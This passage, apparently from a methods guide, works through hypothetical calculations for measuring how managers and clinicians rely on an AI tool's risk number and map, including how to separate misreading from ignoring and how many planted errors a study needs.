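Suppose also that managers with only the number average 1.3, because 30% of them evacuate needlessly, while those with both outputs average 0.8. The improvement of 0.5 happens to equal the map's full value to an ideal user, but 0.3 of it only makes up for the needless evacuations, which a simple instruction to stay could have prevented. Guo and colleagues point out that the measured benefit of extra information can even exceed its theoretical value for this reason.

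If managers who see only the map average 0.65, they capture 70% of the map's value, compared with 40% for managers who also see the number. A display without the number would then be worth trying.

### Did they misread the map or ignore it?

Either ignoring the map or misreading it could produce the 40%. Managers who ignore the map in 60% of cases and use it perfectly in the rest average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Managers who always act on the map but misread the marked district in 45% of cases also average 0.8, if their misreadings are spread evenly over the other districts.

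Their decisions in individual cases would differ. When the map marks the hospital, the first group evacuates 40% of the time and the second 55%. When it marks another district, the first group never evacuates and the second does so 5% of the time. A simpler check is to ask people afterwards which district the map marked.

People can also read the map correctly but give it too little weight. To detect this, testers should ask for a probability as well as a decision. Suppose managers put the risk at 15% when the map marks the hospital and 5% when it doesn't. Both estimates are below 20%, the risk at which evacuating becomes the better choice, so the managers always stay and gain nothing from the map. Yet their estimates distinguish the two situations perfectly, and an ideal user who saw only those estimates could reduce the loss to 0.5. Wu and colleagues use this method to tell whether people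 failed to get information from a display or got it but failed to act on it.

A record of who opened the map is less helpful, because people may open it and still rely too much on the number. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes "looking-but-not-seeing" errors, in which people followed automated advice even though they had opened enough information to show that it was wrong.

### How many cases it takes to see rare errors

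The lung model was wrong in 2.3% of readings. At that error rate, someone who works through 40 ordinary cases has a 39% chance of encountering no errors. Even if a test includes 20 wrong outputs and nobody follows any of them, the true over-reliance rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Suppose the true rate is about 30% and an agency wants to know it to within 5 percentage points. The number of judgements it needs on wrong outputs is

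1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323

At an error rate of 2.3%, that would take about 14,000 ordinary cases. The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. In Senoner and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the radiologists made 565 judgements on wrong predictions, but these covered only five different errors, so recruiting more radiologists would not have shown how people respond to other errors.

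Planting errors makes the test much shorter, but frequent errors may make people more alert, a concern that also applies to the mammography test sets. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias. The frequency of disease matters too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, when only 1% of cases had cancer, readers missed cancers that readers found when half the cases had cancer.

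One compromise is to give each person 50 cases, one of which contains a planted error, and to vary the error from person to person. This keeps the error rate at a realistic 2% and, with 323 people per group, still gives the required precision. The Ohio State team reached 462 participants partly by linking the study to coursework, but few hospitals could find that many radiologists. A hospital could add occasional test cases to routine work over several months, as long as someone intercepts the results before they affect a patient. Planted cases cover only the errors that someone thought of, so the hospital should also review real cases in which the number and the map supported different actions.
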